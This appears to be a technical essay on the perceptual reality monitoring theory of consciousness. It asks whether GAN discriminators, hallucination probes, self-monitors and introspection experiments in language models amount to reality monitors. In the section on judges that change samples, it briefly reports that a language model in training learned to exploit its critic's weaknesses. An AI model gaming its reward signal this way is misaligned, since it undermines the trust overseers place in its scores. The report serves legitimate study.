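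Without right answers, the second-order network can learn to predict the next first-order representation from earlier ones. Its error at time t is

‖h(S_t) − ĥ(S_t)‖²

where h(S_t) is the actual representation and ĥ(S_t) the predicted one. A large error lowers the tag. Demin and colleagues reason that signals from the world are often more predictable than hallucinations caused by random noise. But a car that suddenly pulls out is real and hard to predict, while a tune stuck in your head is imaginary and easy to predict. Prediction error alone would give both the wrong tag.

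A Bayesian version treats perception as a search for the hidden causes of sensory data. The first-order network quickly proposes candidate causes, and the second-order network scores each one by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the data given that cause. For example, an agent that sees a dark shape in a bedroom might give a burglar a prior of 0.001 and a coat on the door 0.2. If the image has a probability of 0.5 given a burglar and 0.1 given a coat, the scores are 0.0005 and 0.02, so the coat is 40 times as probable. Converting these scores to probabilities would require dividing them by the total for all possible causes, which is usually too much to compute. The method therefore ranks interpretations but doesn't directly supply the probability that a tag should contain. Demin and colleagues point to generative flow networks, a recent type of model that can train the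 proposing and scoring networks together.

The last option is adversarial and amounts to a joint discriminator like those from 2016. The first-order network acts as the encoder but produces percepts instead of latent vectors, and the second-order network acts as the discriminator.

In this scheme, every pair from the first-order network is labeled "real" during training, even when the network misclassifies the coat as a burglar. The discriminator would therefore learn to detect the generator's percepts, and would flag a misperception only if it resembled one of them. The generator would also have to keep running after training, perhaps as the agent's imagination, because otherwise every pair the discriminator received during use would come from perception.

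### Agreement between paired models

A GAN's training program can label each image as real or generated because it loads the real ones from a dataset and gets the others from the generator. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, objected that a brain has no such labels. They argued that assuming it does is almost the same as assuming a homunculus, an inner observer who already knows which neural activity represents the world. They replaced the discriminator with a measure of agreement between pairs of models.

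Their cognitive reality monitoring network treats the cortex as many modules, arranged in hierarchies for vision, touch, movement and so on. In a sensory module, an inverse model works upwards and infers an abstract description from a rawer one. A generative model works downwards and reconstructs the rawer description from the abstract one. When both are accurate and the module suits the situation, they agree. The error of a sensory module is

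e² = ‖x − x̂‖² + w × δ²

where x is the bottom-up representation and x̂ the top-down one. The second term adds the module's reward prediction error δ, the gap between the reward it led the animal to expect and the reward that came, with a weight of w.

A network in the prefrontal cortex turns these errors into responsibility signals, one for each module k:

λ_k = e^(−e_k²/σ²) / (the sum of this term over all modules)

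Modules with small errors get large signals, and σ controls how strongly the differences count. At the higher levels, the network also multiplies each signal by a prior estimate. The signals determine how much each module contributes to perception, action and learning. Finally, the network computes their entropy,

S = −Σ λ_k log λ_k

which is low when one module dominates. Kawato and Cortese propose that a person is conscious of a module's content when the entropy is low and that module's signal is high.

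If the prior is ignored, three modules with e²/σ² values of 0, 3 and 3 have signals of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the entropy is 0.37. If all three values are 3, each signal is 1/3 and the entropy rises to its maximum of 1.10. Kawato and Cortese interpret high entropy as a sign that no module fits the situation, and compare it to a GAN discriminator classifying its input as artificial.

But three modules with no error also have signals of 1/3 and an entropy of 1.10. Values of 10, 13 and 13 give an entropy of 0.37 again, although every module now fits badly. Only the differences between the values affect the result, as with the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier. Entropy therefore shows whether one module fits better than the rest, but not how well it fits.

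Agreement between the generative and inverse models may not show whether a signal came from the senses or from imagination. When someone imagines a face, the generative model could produce activity in lower areas that the inverse model decodes as a face. The mismatch would then be small, even with no face in view.

Kawato and Cortese explain a related case, decoded neurofeedback, in which people learn to produce a particular pattern of activity in one brain area. The pattern changes their behaviour, but they are unaware of what it represents. On Kawato and Cortese's account, they remain unaware because the areas above and below contain no matching information, so the paired models disagree.

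The prior comes from another network, which learns to predict the responsibility signals from high-level representations alone. Of the model's parts, Kawato and Cortese liken this network most closely to a GAN discriminator. The responsibility signals serve as its training labels, so nobody has to mark activity as real or imagined.

Their main evidence is a 2020 experiment by Cortese and others, in which the better of two actions depended on a pattern in the participant's own brain activity. Participants didn't know what the pattern was, but they learned to choose well within several hundred trials. When they were more confident, their reward prediction errors were smaller. That finding motivated the model's account of consciousness, so it isn't an independent test of that account.

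Cortese and Kawato (2024), in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, describe the obstacles to testing whether the brain has such a network. Researchers generally can't directly access the brain's paired models, don't know where one module ends and the next begins, and lack a description of how representations become more abstract. They could, however, test one prediction with behaviour alone. Because each module has its own signal, the theory predicts that people should judge their confidence in several decisions as well and as fast as in a single one.

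Surprising events are a problem for the model because they cause large errors, which under the model should keep them unconscious. Cortese and Kawato reply that the brain can concentrate on the relevant modules and quickly reduce the error. That may be right, but it makes the model harder to refute.

### Removing a self-monitor

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built a monitoring module, called the self-model, into some agents and then removed it. The agents act in a simple grid world and have a shared memory of four slots, called the workspace. The self-model takes 89 numbers as input: 64 from the agent's recurrent state, 16 that summarise the workspace, 7 scores for possible actions, and 2 measures of uncertainty. It receives no direct input from the grid.

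The agent sees a faint cue of one of two types and moves to the zone that matches it. On half the trials, it also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which scores +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. A lower confidence scores 0. During training, the confidence output learned from labels for whether the agent's intended answer was correct, much like the first method on Demin and colleagues' list.

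Phua then set the self-model's output to zero in the trained agents and changed nothing else. Across 20 separately trained agents, accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 88.2%. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Phua compares this result to blindsight.

Much of this result follows from the wiring. The actions bypassed the self-model, which was the only input to the confidence output. With that input fixed at zero, confidence stayed at about 0.54 on every trial, so it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that confidence judgements need a separate module. An agent with a second path from the workspace to the confidence output might have kept some ability to make them.

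In a control experiment, Phua removed the workspace but kept the self-model. Confidence again fell to chance level (0.49), so the self-model had depended on the workspace's contents. In one of the trained agents, confidence was uninformative even with nothing removed, and a simple linear readout of the workspace did better than the self-model.

Another experiment added noise to the workspace slots. In agents without a self-model, noise at only about 4% of the signal's size cut accuracy at the moments of report to 75%, while agents with a self-model stayed above 80% even at 50% noise. But the latter were just as robust after Phua switched off the self-model and used the workspace to choose actions, so monitoring during use can't fully explain their robustness.

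The self-model reads the agent's internal states while the agent acts, but those states all come from a noisy cue, not from imagination. The self-model's judgment determines the agent's bet but does not change its answer about the cue. Phua states that the agents are not conscious.

### Probes in language models

A much simpler monitor can work on a much larger network. Language models sometimes invent names, dates and citations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect such inventions from the model's hidden activations while it writes. For each token i, the basic probe takes the activation vector h_i from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes

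p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h_i + b)))

where the weights w and the number b are all it has to learn. The result estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented item, so a high value means "fabricated", the reverse of a discriminator's score. The probe runs in the same pass that produces the text and adds almost no computation.

Obeso and colleagues collected long factual answers from the models to label. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model, picked out the names, dates and citations and used web search to check them. Items counted as fabricated if the search found no support or too little information. The labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in passages with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling system caught 729 of the 904 errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

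Each label covers a whole item, but the mistake may lie in one token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong. As training proceeds, the loss therefore puts more weight on the highest token score in each item. The aim is for at least one token in an invented item to score high and for every token in a genuine item to score low.

On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the basic probe gave a random fabricated item a higher score than a random supported one 87% of the time. This rose to 90% when Obeso and colleagues also trained small adjustments to the model's earlier layers, with a penalty to limit changes in its behaviour. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ and needs more computation, reached 71%. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used similar annotated text to compare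 linear probes with small multi-layer ones on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both kinds did better than the paper's baselines.

Though trained only on invented names, the probes also picked out wrong answers to mathematics problems. A probe trained on one model could detect fabrications in text by other models, so it can't depend entirely on a trace that the model leaves when it makes something up. The activations more likely reflect how well a statement fits what the model has learned, whoever wrote it.

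That makes the probe a monitor of reliability, which is half of what PRM requires. It doesn't sort signals by origin, because its labels separate supported from unsupported items within the model's own answers. Its scores go to the user or to a surrounding program, and the model keeps writing as before unless that program intervenes. As a proof of concept, Obeso and colleagues had the system decline to answer when the scores indicated high risk, which changes what the user receives but doesn't correct what the model treats as true.

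### Discriminators for imagined events

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict the results of possible actions. If the model is wrong, the agent may choose badly. *Discriminator Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Haghgoo, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a discriminator to correct for the model's errors during planning.

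The discriminator receives a transition, meaning a state, an action and the next state. In training, the state and action always come from real experience, and the next state comes either from the environment or from the learned model. The exponential of an ideal discriminator's logit is the ratio of the next state's true probability to its probability under the model. The planner multiplies each imagined reward by the ratios of all the transitions that led to it.

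Suppose an action leads to a crash 10% of the time, but the model generates a crash 30% of the time. A safe outcome is worth 10 and a crash is worth −50. The true average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, but the model's average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so the agent would avoid a good action. An ideal discriminator gives crashes a weight of 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, and safe outcomes a weight of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which brings the model's average back to 4.

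Haghgoo and colleagues tested this on two simulated driving tasks. In IcyRoad, a fast car may swerve off the road to either side. In Intersection, an oncoming car turns left or right with equal probability. A model that predicts a single bell curve handles these situations poorly, because it puts much of its probability on outcomes that never happen. They also tried a model that allows several peaks, as well as a new training objective that focuses the model on high-reward outcomes and uses the discriminator to correct the resulting bias. The table gives average returns with standard errors.

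| Method | IcyRoad, one peak | IcyRoad, several peaks | Intersection, one peak | Intersection, several peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 0.71 ± 1.72 | 5.34 ± 0.84 | 62.67 ± 22.10 | 29.58 ± 0.11 |
| With discriminator | 4.88 ± 0.50 | 3.30 ± 2.75 | 87.79 ± 15.34 | 60.18 ± 19.58 |
| With discriminator and new objective | 2.32 ± 1.76 | 7.94 ± 0.92 | 46.76 ± 9.54 | 97.72 ± 5.13 |

The discriminator alone raised the average in three of the four columns, and the full method was best with the more flexible model. But each figure comes from only three runs, and several of the errors are large.

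In this design, a real-versus-generated score changes what an agent does, which is true of few of the others. But during planning, the discriminator receives only imagined transitions. The program keeps these separate from the agent's current observations, so the agent never has to work out whether it is seeing a car or imagining one. After the first imagined step, each transition also starts from an imagined state, and the discriminator was not trained on such states.

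*Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (2022) uses the discriminator's judgement during training rather than during use. The agent learns its policy from expert demonstrations and imagined transitions, and the method weights each imagined transition by 1/(1 − d), where d is the discriminator's output. Since d is kept between 0.1 and 0.9, a convincing transition can count about nine times as much as a poor one.

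### Whose word was it?

In a conversation, a language model has to distinguish the user's words from its own. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested this ability with a task from human memory research. The model either received a pair of words and copied the second, or received one word and supplied a partner. It then reported whether the second word had come from outside or from itself, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. The study used six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, each with at least 12 billion parameters. These models are well behind the strongest models of 2026.

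When the question came right after the word, every model recognised its own words 100% of the time. Results for the user's words varied. Llama 3.3 scored 94.4% when all the questions came in one message and 100% when they came one after another. The smallest Gemma model scored 47.9% when they came one after another. The best predictor of a wrong answer was an earlier failure to copy the user's word correctly.

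In a second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about source. Without feedback, they now recognised the user's words 76.3% of the time and their own only 38.5% of the time. These figures average about 57%, where guessing would give 50%, and in the study's own analysis, most models could hardly tell the sources apart. Ranjan and colleagues see the gap as consistent with a theory of human memory in which perceived items leave richer traces, but a simpler explanation is that the models tended to answer "external" whatever the source.

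Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 on the shorter blocks (d′ measures discrimination, and guessing scores 0). Telling it after each answer whether it was right raised its d′ to 2.28 but made its confidence misleading, since a correct judgement had higher confidence than a wrong one only 34% of the time. With the same feedback, the smallest Gemma model began to give reversed answers, and its d′ fell to −0.95.

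The signals in this task differ in origin, and the question is about a particular word. But the study measured only behaviour, so it can't show what information the models used to answer. A conversation normally records who wrote each word, and a model could use that record without monitoring any internal state. Ranjan and colleagues also used the software's default limit on how much text the models could take in, so some errors might have occurred because early trials no longer fit within that limit. In the task, the verdict affected only the answer and, in some runs, the feedback.

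### Confidence and injected concepts

Language models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be right, but this doesn't by itself show that they meet HOT-2, the indicator that requires a monitor to tell reliable perceptual representations from noise. A model may reach a sensible estimate without access to its internal states, by noticing that a question is hard, rereading its answer as it would anyone else's, or using what it learned from its training data about how well similar models do on such questions. It is also unclear which of a language model's states should count as perceptual, since a trivia question tests memory and reasoning as well as reading.

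One way to control for outside information is to give it to a second model too. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained two models on records of the first model's behaviour, then asked both to predict what the first model would do on new tasks. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, which suggests that it had some information the records didn't contain. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, and predicting one's own behaviour isn't the same as judging whether a perception is reliable. A closer test of HOT-2 would disturb a model's activations so that it got worse at certain reading tasks, then check whether its confidence fell on only those tasks.

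In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers change the activity in one layer of a model by adding a pattern that represents a concept, then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. A trial succeeds only if the model's answer reports the injection and then names the concept. The report must come first because the model could otherwise infer from the word in its own answer that something odd had happened.

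With 50 randomly chosen concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 did best when researchers injected the concept about two thirds of the way through its layers. At even later layers, it sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after naming the concept. The researchers computed each concept's pattern at the same layer where they injected it, so the peak may partly reflect where the patterns represent concepts well, and doesn't by itself show where a monitor is.

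Reporting an injected concept is closer to PRM's sorting of internal signals than giving a confidence rating is, because injected activity has a different origin from the activity that the prompt produces, and a successful report identifies one particular concept. But the model is answering a direct question about injected thoughts, whereas PRM's monitor works automatically, and in this test the model's verdict is used only to answer that question.

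## Is a discriminator's score a judgement about what is real?

Lau has suggested that GANs may already have two of PRM's four indicators. The generator would supply the generative perception of HOT-1, and the discriminator the monitor of HOT-2.

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), who drew up the indicators, take this suggestion seriously. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, they call the discriminator comparable to PRM's monitor when discussing how engineers might implement the theory. But the GAN-based system they sketch, which resembles the adversarial scheme of Demin and colleagues, adds a perception network to the usual generator and discriminator. After training, the discriminator would score the perception network's output, and a threshold on that score would determine whether the output is labelled "real". In 2023, they knew of no attempt to implement PRM in a machine.

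Lau explains the analogy in the Big Think essay *The consciousness battle*, which defends John Locke's idea of an inner organ that monitors the senses. Critics asked why there would be a second organ instead of a check built into the first. Lau answers that perception and imagination share neurons, so something else has to tell them apart. During learning, this discriminator would also act as an adversary that helps the perceptual system learn to predict. A discriminator that developers keep after training at least runs at the right time for the first job, telling perception from imagination during use.

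Five arguments count against calling a discriminator a reality monitor. PRM's defenders themselves make the argument about belief and action. The other four are this report's own applications of known results.

### Nothing a pure generator makes is real

Once training ends, the discriminator in a GAN that only makes pictures receives images only from the generator, so the correct label is always "generated". Some images still score 0.9 because the discriminator learned its scores on a mixture that was half real.

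Bayes' rule shows how much the mixture matters. Let r be an image's density ratio and π the share of real images among those the discriminator receives. The probability that the image is real is

P(real) = πr / (πr + 1 − π)

For an even mixture, this reduces to r / (r + 1), the ideal discriminator's output. A score of 0.9 therefore means r = 9. If only 1% of the images are real, r is still 9, but the probability that the image is real is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.99), or about 0.08.

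| Share of real images during use | Probability that an image scoring 0.9 is real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0% | 0 |

As long as some of the images are real, a higher score still means a higher probability of being real. When none are, that probability is zero for every image, so the ranking is still useful for rejection sampling but doesn't show which images are more likely to be real.

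The best reply is that the problem lies in the system around the discriminator. Someone lying in a dark room with their eyes shut gets almost no visual signals from outside, but they still have a reality monitor, which they would use again as soon as they opened their eyes. Similarly, a discriminator connected to a camera as well as a generator would have real inputs to distinguish from generated ones.

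Some image editing comes close to this. When a token-based generator replaces part of a photograph, the rest of the photograph's tokens stay, so a judge such as Token-Critic would receive both real and generated tokens, as it did in training. The editing program could use the judge to find poor replacements, but it wouldn't need one to tell which tokens were generated, because it already has a record of which ones it replaced.

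A discriminator with a camera would also need the base rate of real images, which it could estimate from its own classifications. Suppose its threshold passes 80% of real images and 10% of generated ones. If 10.7% of recent images passed, then the share of real images, π, is (0.107 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 1%. The system could correct each score by adding log(π / (1 − π)) to the logit.

This works only while neither pass rate changes. If the generator improved until 12% of its images passed, the system would conclude that about 3% of the images it received were real, even when none were. Michel attributes blindsight to a similarly outdated estimate.

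### A fooled discriminator detects nothing

If GAN training succeeds completely, the ideal score is 1/2 for every image. The density ratio is then 1, so the formula above returns π, the base rate. If 1% of a system's states were real, such a judge could label every state "generated" and be right 99% of the time.

In practice, GANs never reach the point where the discriminator can't tell real samples from generated ones. But its ability to do so depends on the generator's faults, so a system whose generator improved would gradually become worse at telling them apart.

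A better reply is to give the judge some evidence besides the image. Even if a system's perceived and imagined images were identical in content, it could also register whether it was trying to produce an image. In a made-up example, this signal accompanies 90% of imagined states and 20% of perceived ones. When the signal is absent, the ratio of perceived to imagined is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, which gives a score of 0.89 on an even mixture. When it is present, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, and the score is 0.18. The judge can still sort the images, although their content no longer helps.

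People may make little use of such a signal, at least for faint patterns, since Dijkstra and Fleming's participants didn't discount gratings that matched what they were deliberately imagining.

Gershman explains why the edge of the visual field looks sharp by proposing that the discriminator is sometimes fooled. A discriminator would be useless to him only if everything fooled it.

He also predicts that damage to the discriminator would distort learning, because the brain would treat imagined stimuli as data. Researchers could test this by studying how people with prefrontal damage or schizophrenia learn statistical patterns. But a positive result would mainly support the idea that the brain learns adversarially, and would be much weaker evidence that the discriminator makes perceptions conscious.

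### A judgement about a picture or about the system's own state

An image discriminator's verdict looks like a first-order judgement about an object, much like the verdict of a machine that checks banknotes.

The difference has practical consequences. Picture a robot whose camera and imagination both write to the same array of pixels. Its discriminator has learned to tell photographs from generated pictures. An accurate discriminator of this kind and an accurate reality monitor would give these verdicts:

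| What fills the array | Discriminator | Reality monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's view of a cat | Real | From outside |
| The camera's view of a generated cat on a screen | Generated | From outside |
| A flawless imagined cat | Real | From inside |
| A crude imagined cat | Generated | From inside |

The discriminator and a monitor agree about the cat in the room and the crude imagined cat, so a test with only those two cases would make the discriminator look like a monitor. They disagree about the other two cases. The discriminator rejects the generated cat on a screen, even though the robot is accurately perceiving a screen, and accepts the flawless imagined cat, even though the robot is only imagining it.

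One reply is that the mistake comes from the training labels. If the designers had labelled each array by whether it came from the camera or the imagination, the same network would have learned the monitor's distinction, as far as the pixels allow. It would then be judging states of the robot, even though its input looked the same.

Gershman calls the discriminator a higher-order representation on similar grounds, because it represents whether lower-level perceptual representations are real or imagined.

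On Butlin and colleagues' account of PRM, whether an output means "real" also depends on whether the system as a whole tends to take the content as real when it receives that output. By this standard, two identical networks with identical inputs could differ. If one sorted pictures for a website and the other sorted percepts for an agent, only the second would be judging what is real for the system it belongs to.

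PRM is vague about what the monitor judges. Phillips and Brown, who reviewed Lau's *In Consciousness We Trust* in 2022, ask whether the tag applies to single neurons, to populations, to one level of the perceptual hierarchy or to the whole hierarchy. If the robot imagined a cat on the real sofa in front of it, a single tag for the whole array would be wrong about either the cat or the sofa.

### The score changes the sample and leaves no mark

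Rejection and guidance use the score to select or change an image, and the image normally carries no record of the score afterwards. PRM's monitor instead attaches a judgement to a representation and leaves that representation in place.

Michel gives an example in which the verdict seems to matter more than the strength of the signal. In motion-induced blindness, a stationary bright yellow disc can vanish from awareness while a grid of blue crosses rotates behind it. One hypothesis is that the visual system treats the disc as a flaw in the eye, because a damaged spot on the retina would also stay still as the scene moved. Michel suggests that the monitor may discard the disc's signal for this reason, however salient it is.

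Using a judge's score to change a sample makes the score worse evidence about the result. Suppose the score is the sum of an image's true quality and an error, and that one set of pixels affects only the quality while another affects only the error, three times as strongly. A gradient step changes each pixel in proportion to its effect on the score, so it changes the second set three times as much, and each unit of that change has three times the effect. The error therefore grows nine times as much as the quality and accounts for 90% of the increase in the score.

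The same thing happens in practice, although real judges and images are messier than this. Strong optimisation against reward models can fill images with artifacts while their scores rise, and a language model in training has learned to exploit its critic's weaknesses. A score of 0.99 is weaker evidence that a picture is realistic when a sampler has pushed the score up than when the picture scored 0.99 without that push.

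A developer could store the judge's last score beside the image, or a score for each token if the judge is Token-Critic. A second judge that takes no part in sampling could assess the finished image to avoid inflated scores. This would help only to the extent that the two judges made different errors, which they might not if both learned from the same data.

A judge can also influence the state it assesses and still count as a judge. Michel speculates that the brain's monitor may also control how long the perceptual system gathers evidence. The monitor would let perception settle on an interpretation once the signal was reliable enough, and would allow more time if the signal was ambiguous. It would then affect which percept forms and still label that percept afterwards. Guidance similarly affects which image forms, and a designer could add the label by keeping the judge's verdict for as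 long as the system uses the image.

### No belief or action depends on the verdict

Michel and Lau set out what a reality monitor has to do in *Higher-order theories do just fine* (2021). It must distinguish sensory activity the system generates itself from activity the world triggers, and meaningful signals from noise. "Most importantly", its output must go to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They argue that if its output didn't go there, the mechanism would not be performing its function at all.

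PRM's proponents call a system general if any belief in it can in principle bear on any other belief or on what to do, and a rule for deleting low-scoring pictures is nothing like that.

The verdict must also carry assertoric force. In the Big Think essay, Lau contrasts a magician's vanishing act, which looks real even when you know it is a trick, with a weather website that reports dry weather when five friends tell you it is raining. You would disregard the website. If an agent treated a discriminator's score as one more piece of evidence, other evidence could override it just as easily.

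Butlin and colleagues describe a design that might avoid this. Its reasoning network would be a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which weights each piece of information by the similarity between a query and that item's key. They propose multiplying this similarity by the percept's "real" tag. The reasoning network would receive percepts that were already weighted and could not change their tags, so it could conclude that a percept was false and still be influenced by it.

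The effect of the tags depends on where they are applied. Suppose two percepts both have a similarity of 2, with tags of 0.9 and 0.1. If the tags multiply the similarities before the softmax, the products are 1.8 and 0.2, which the softmax turns into shares of influence of 83% and 17%. Lowering the second tag to zero would still leave that percept with a 14% share, because a softmax gives some influence even to a similarity of zero. Butlin and colleagues want the tags to work as masks, so it would be safer to multiply the shares themselves.

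They acknowledge that this ensures only the stubborn influence, and that the reasoning network might still not form beliefs. They suggest, as a plausible minimum, that the system should reason about how to achieve its goals and choose its actions accordingly.

The argument leaves open whether a discriminator could be part of a reality monitor, but it shows that a discriminator would be only a small part. Most of what PRM requires here is an agent, and adding a discriminator to an image generator doesn't make it one. The planner from the driving experiments goes further, because it weights imagined outcomes by a discriminator's ratios and its choices therefore depend on them. But it uses the ratios to correct its forecasts, and it has no separate beliefs about the present that they could contradict.

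### Does the theory make consciousness too cheap?

If engineers could supply each missing part, PRM might imply that some very simple machines are conscious. One example is a device with three artificial neurons. The first holds a brightness value, which comes from either a light sensor or a memory. The second has learned to output 1 for values that look like the sensor's rather than the memory's. The third turns a wheel when it receives a 1. On a loose reading, this device has two sources of perceptual activity, a monitor that sorts them, and behaviour that depends on the monitor's output.

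In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) raise this kind of problem for many theories. They build on the small network argument, which Herzog and two co-authors published in 2007. According to that argument, many theories imply that networks with fewer than ten neurons are conscious.

They argue that higher-order theories face a dilemma. If a higher-order thought is just a second stage of computation that represents the first, any two-stage computer program would be conscious. If it is a thought in the everyday sense, the theories give no way to tell which animals or machines have one. Requiring a minimum size wouldn't help, because millions of neurons that all do the same thing behave like a single neuron.

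Michel and Lau reply that a handful of units couldn't meet PRM's requirements. They argue that a system must separate imagination from perception, which is a hard computational task, and pass the result to a system capable of general reasoning. The three-neuron device meets neither requirement, because its sorting task is trivial and its output goes to a wheel rather than a belief system. They add that no AI system of the time met the requirements, whether its networks were small or large.

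They accept that a machine that met these conditions would, in principle, be conscious. They think building one may be much harder than it sounds, because it would have to match the brain's performance in real time and not every material can support every function. An efficient version might have to resemble a nervous system so closely that it was "essentially" biological. This is a guess about engineering, and it doesn't change what the theory implies about such a machine if someone built one.

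Doerig and colleagues anticipated that a theory's defenders might add a requirement to exclude small networks. They warn that the added requirement may explain more about consciousness than the original mechanism does. If general reasoning is what separates a person from the three-neuron device, the monitor may explain little about why the person is conscious.

PRM can answer this by pointing to blindsight. A person with blindsight has the same powers of reasoning whether an object appears in the blind or the sighted part of their visual field, so those powers can't explain why they report seeing it only in the sighted part. The monitor is supposed to explain which of a mind's states are conscious, while general reasoning is a condition for having the relevant kind of mind. I think this answer is good only if PRM is right about blindsight. Rival theories explain the same patients without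 a monitor.

The word "general" is also undefined. Any line between reasoning that is general enough and reasoning that isn't would be hard to test, because there are no agreed cases of conscious and unconscious processing in simple networks to compare.

Lau's position is awkward. According to Phillips and Brown, he objects to global workspace theories partly because they imply that very simple programs and robots may be conscious, yet he accepts that people could build relatively simple conscious robots with the right kind of monitor. Michel says that a robot with colour sensors, a monitor and a general belief system is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would look like. These positions are consistent if the robot is simple only in its senses. A machine that can use any belief in reasoning about any other is not simple, and PRM avoids counting very simple machines as conscious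 only by requiring that ability.

### How much of the theory is the analogy?

Phillips and Brown also complain that Lau says little about how the monitor computes its verdicts, beyond the broad comparison with GANs. This weakens any argument from resemblance. If the monitor is described mainly as a GAN discriminator, a GAN discriminator will fit the description, so its fit is little evidence that it does what the brain's monitor does.

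The comparison is also incomplete because a GAN discriminator distinguishes only two categories, while a person's sensory activity may reflect perception, memory, imagination or noise. Phillips and Brown ask whether one mechanism makes a single decision among these four, or whether related decisions happen in different places for different purposes. Engineers could easily build a classifier with four outputs, but that wouldn't show which arrangement the brain has.

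Lau places the monitor in the prefrontal cortex and doubts that many non-human species are conscious, although the Big Think essay makes an exception for primates that seem amazed by magic tricks. Phillips and Brown point out that animals without a prefrontal cortex presumably have just as much noise in their sensory systems, and they still get around. If these animals filter the noise in some other way, defenders of PRM have to explain whether that filter also produces consciousness, and why humans need a different one. The same question about consciousness applies to a machine that separates signal from noise well enough to act, but by a method unlike a discriminator.

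People are overconfident about what they see at the edge of their vision, and Lau attributes this to a lower threshold there. Phillips and Brown find two readings of this in his book. Either people's peripheral experience is poor and they wrongly judge it to be rich, or the monitor passes weak signals as genuine perception and the experience really is rich, though unreliable. Both readings involve a signal, a score and a threshold, and both predict the same overconfident reports, but passing the threshold makes the content conscious only on the second reading. Finding a similar threshold in an artificial system would therefore not settle whether its verdicts produced experiences or only reports.
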